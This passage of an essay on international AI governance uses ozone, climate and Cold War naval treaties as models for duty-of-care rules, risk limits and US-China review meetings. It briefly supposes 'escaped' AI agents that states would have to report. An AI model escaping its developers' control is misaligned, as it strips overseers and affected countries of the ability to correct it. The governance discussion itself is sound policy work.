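In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspections could expose companies' confidential information. It may now be more open to some forms of verification. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". If the United States accepts a system that lets foreigners check laboratories, it will be harder to argue that any outside check on AI developers would violate its sovereignty.

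### Diligence now, numbers later

States could avoid some of these difficulties by applying the duty of care now and negotiating limits as they learn more. They did this to protect the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, they promised "appropriate measures" but set no limits on any chemical. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica two months later, and in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century, with ten extra years for developing countries. The parties can tighten the limits on these chemicals by a two-thirds vote that binds the minority, although they have always reached consensus.

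Under the protocol, states consented once to a procedure that could later bind them against their will. They accepted this partly because the chemicals were easy to count, few companies made them, and substitutes were on the way. Frontier AI also has few producers, but nobody can yet measure its risk, and a company that limits its models has no substitute that does the same job. The first numerical requirements for AI would therefore probably have to concern conduct, such as how soon a state must report an escaped agent to the countries it may affect.

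Alternatively, each state could publish its own numerical risk limit, as it does for emissions in its national climate plan. The United States might announce the highest yearly risk it would allow from any model, and other states could criticise the figure. This respects consent, since each government picks its own limit. However, India's complaint about scrutiny of national climate plans shows the difficulty. If judges use diligence to decide whether a self-chosen target is ambitious enough, governments have a reason to choose vague targets or publish none.

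The same fear could spoil negotiations on a shared number. Russia told the Assembly that 1.5 °C is a political goal and not a binding threshold, and China recalled that the Paris Agreement also refers to staying well below 2 °C. Both were resisting the treatment of a goal as binding after governments had endorsed it at climate conferences. Negotiators of an AI agreement who have seen this may refuse to write down even a provisional figure. They could reduce the danger by stating the figure's legal effect in the text, for example that it guides research and reporting for five years and that no one may cite it as proof of a breach. Such a clause would weaken the number, but states could still use it to collect evidence, which is better than never agreeing on a stronger one.

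Two rival states have also applied a standard of conduct without a numerical limit or a judge. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to prevent incidents at sea, after years in which their warships and aircraft had harassed one another. The Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances between ships. The Americans resisted, and the two settled on a duty to remain "well clear" to avoid the risk of collision. Officers from both navies then met every year to review incidents and apply the vague standard case by case. They kept the arrangement going through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

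An AI version could start with the United States and China, whose officials would meet each year to examine escaped agents, stolen weights and attempts at biological misuse. Both governments could accept it without submitting to a central authority. It would work less well for countries such as Australia and Kenya, which would have no seat at the meetings. The two navies each had ships the other could endanger, so each wanted the other to be careful, but Kenya has no comparable threat to make. Unless Washington and Beijing invited affected states, or at least sent them the findings, the two largest states of origin would decide between themselves how much risk everybody else should bear.
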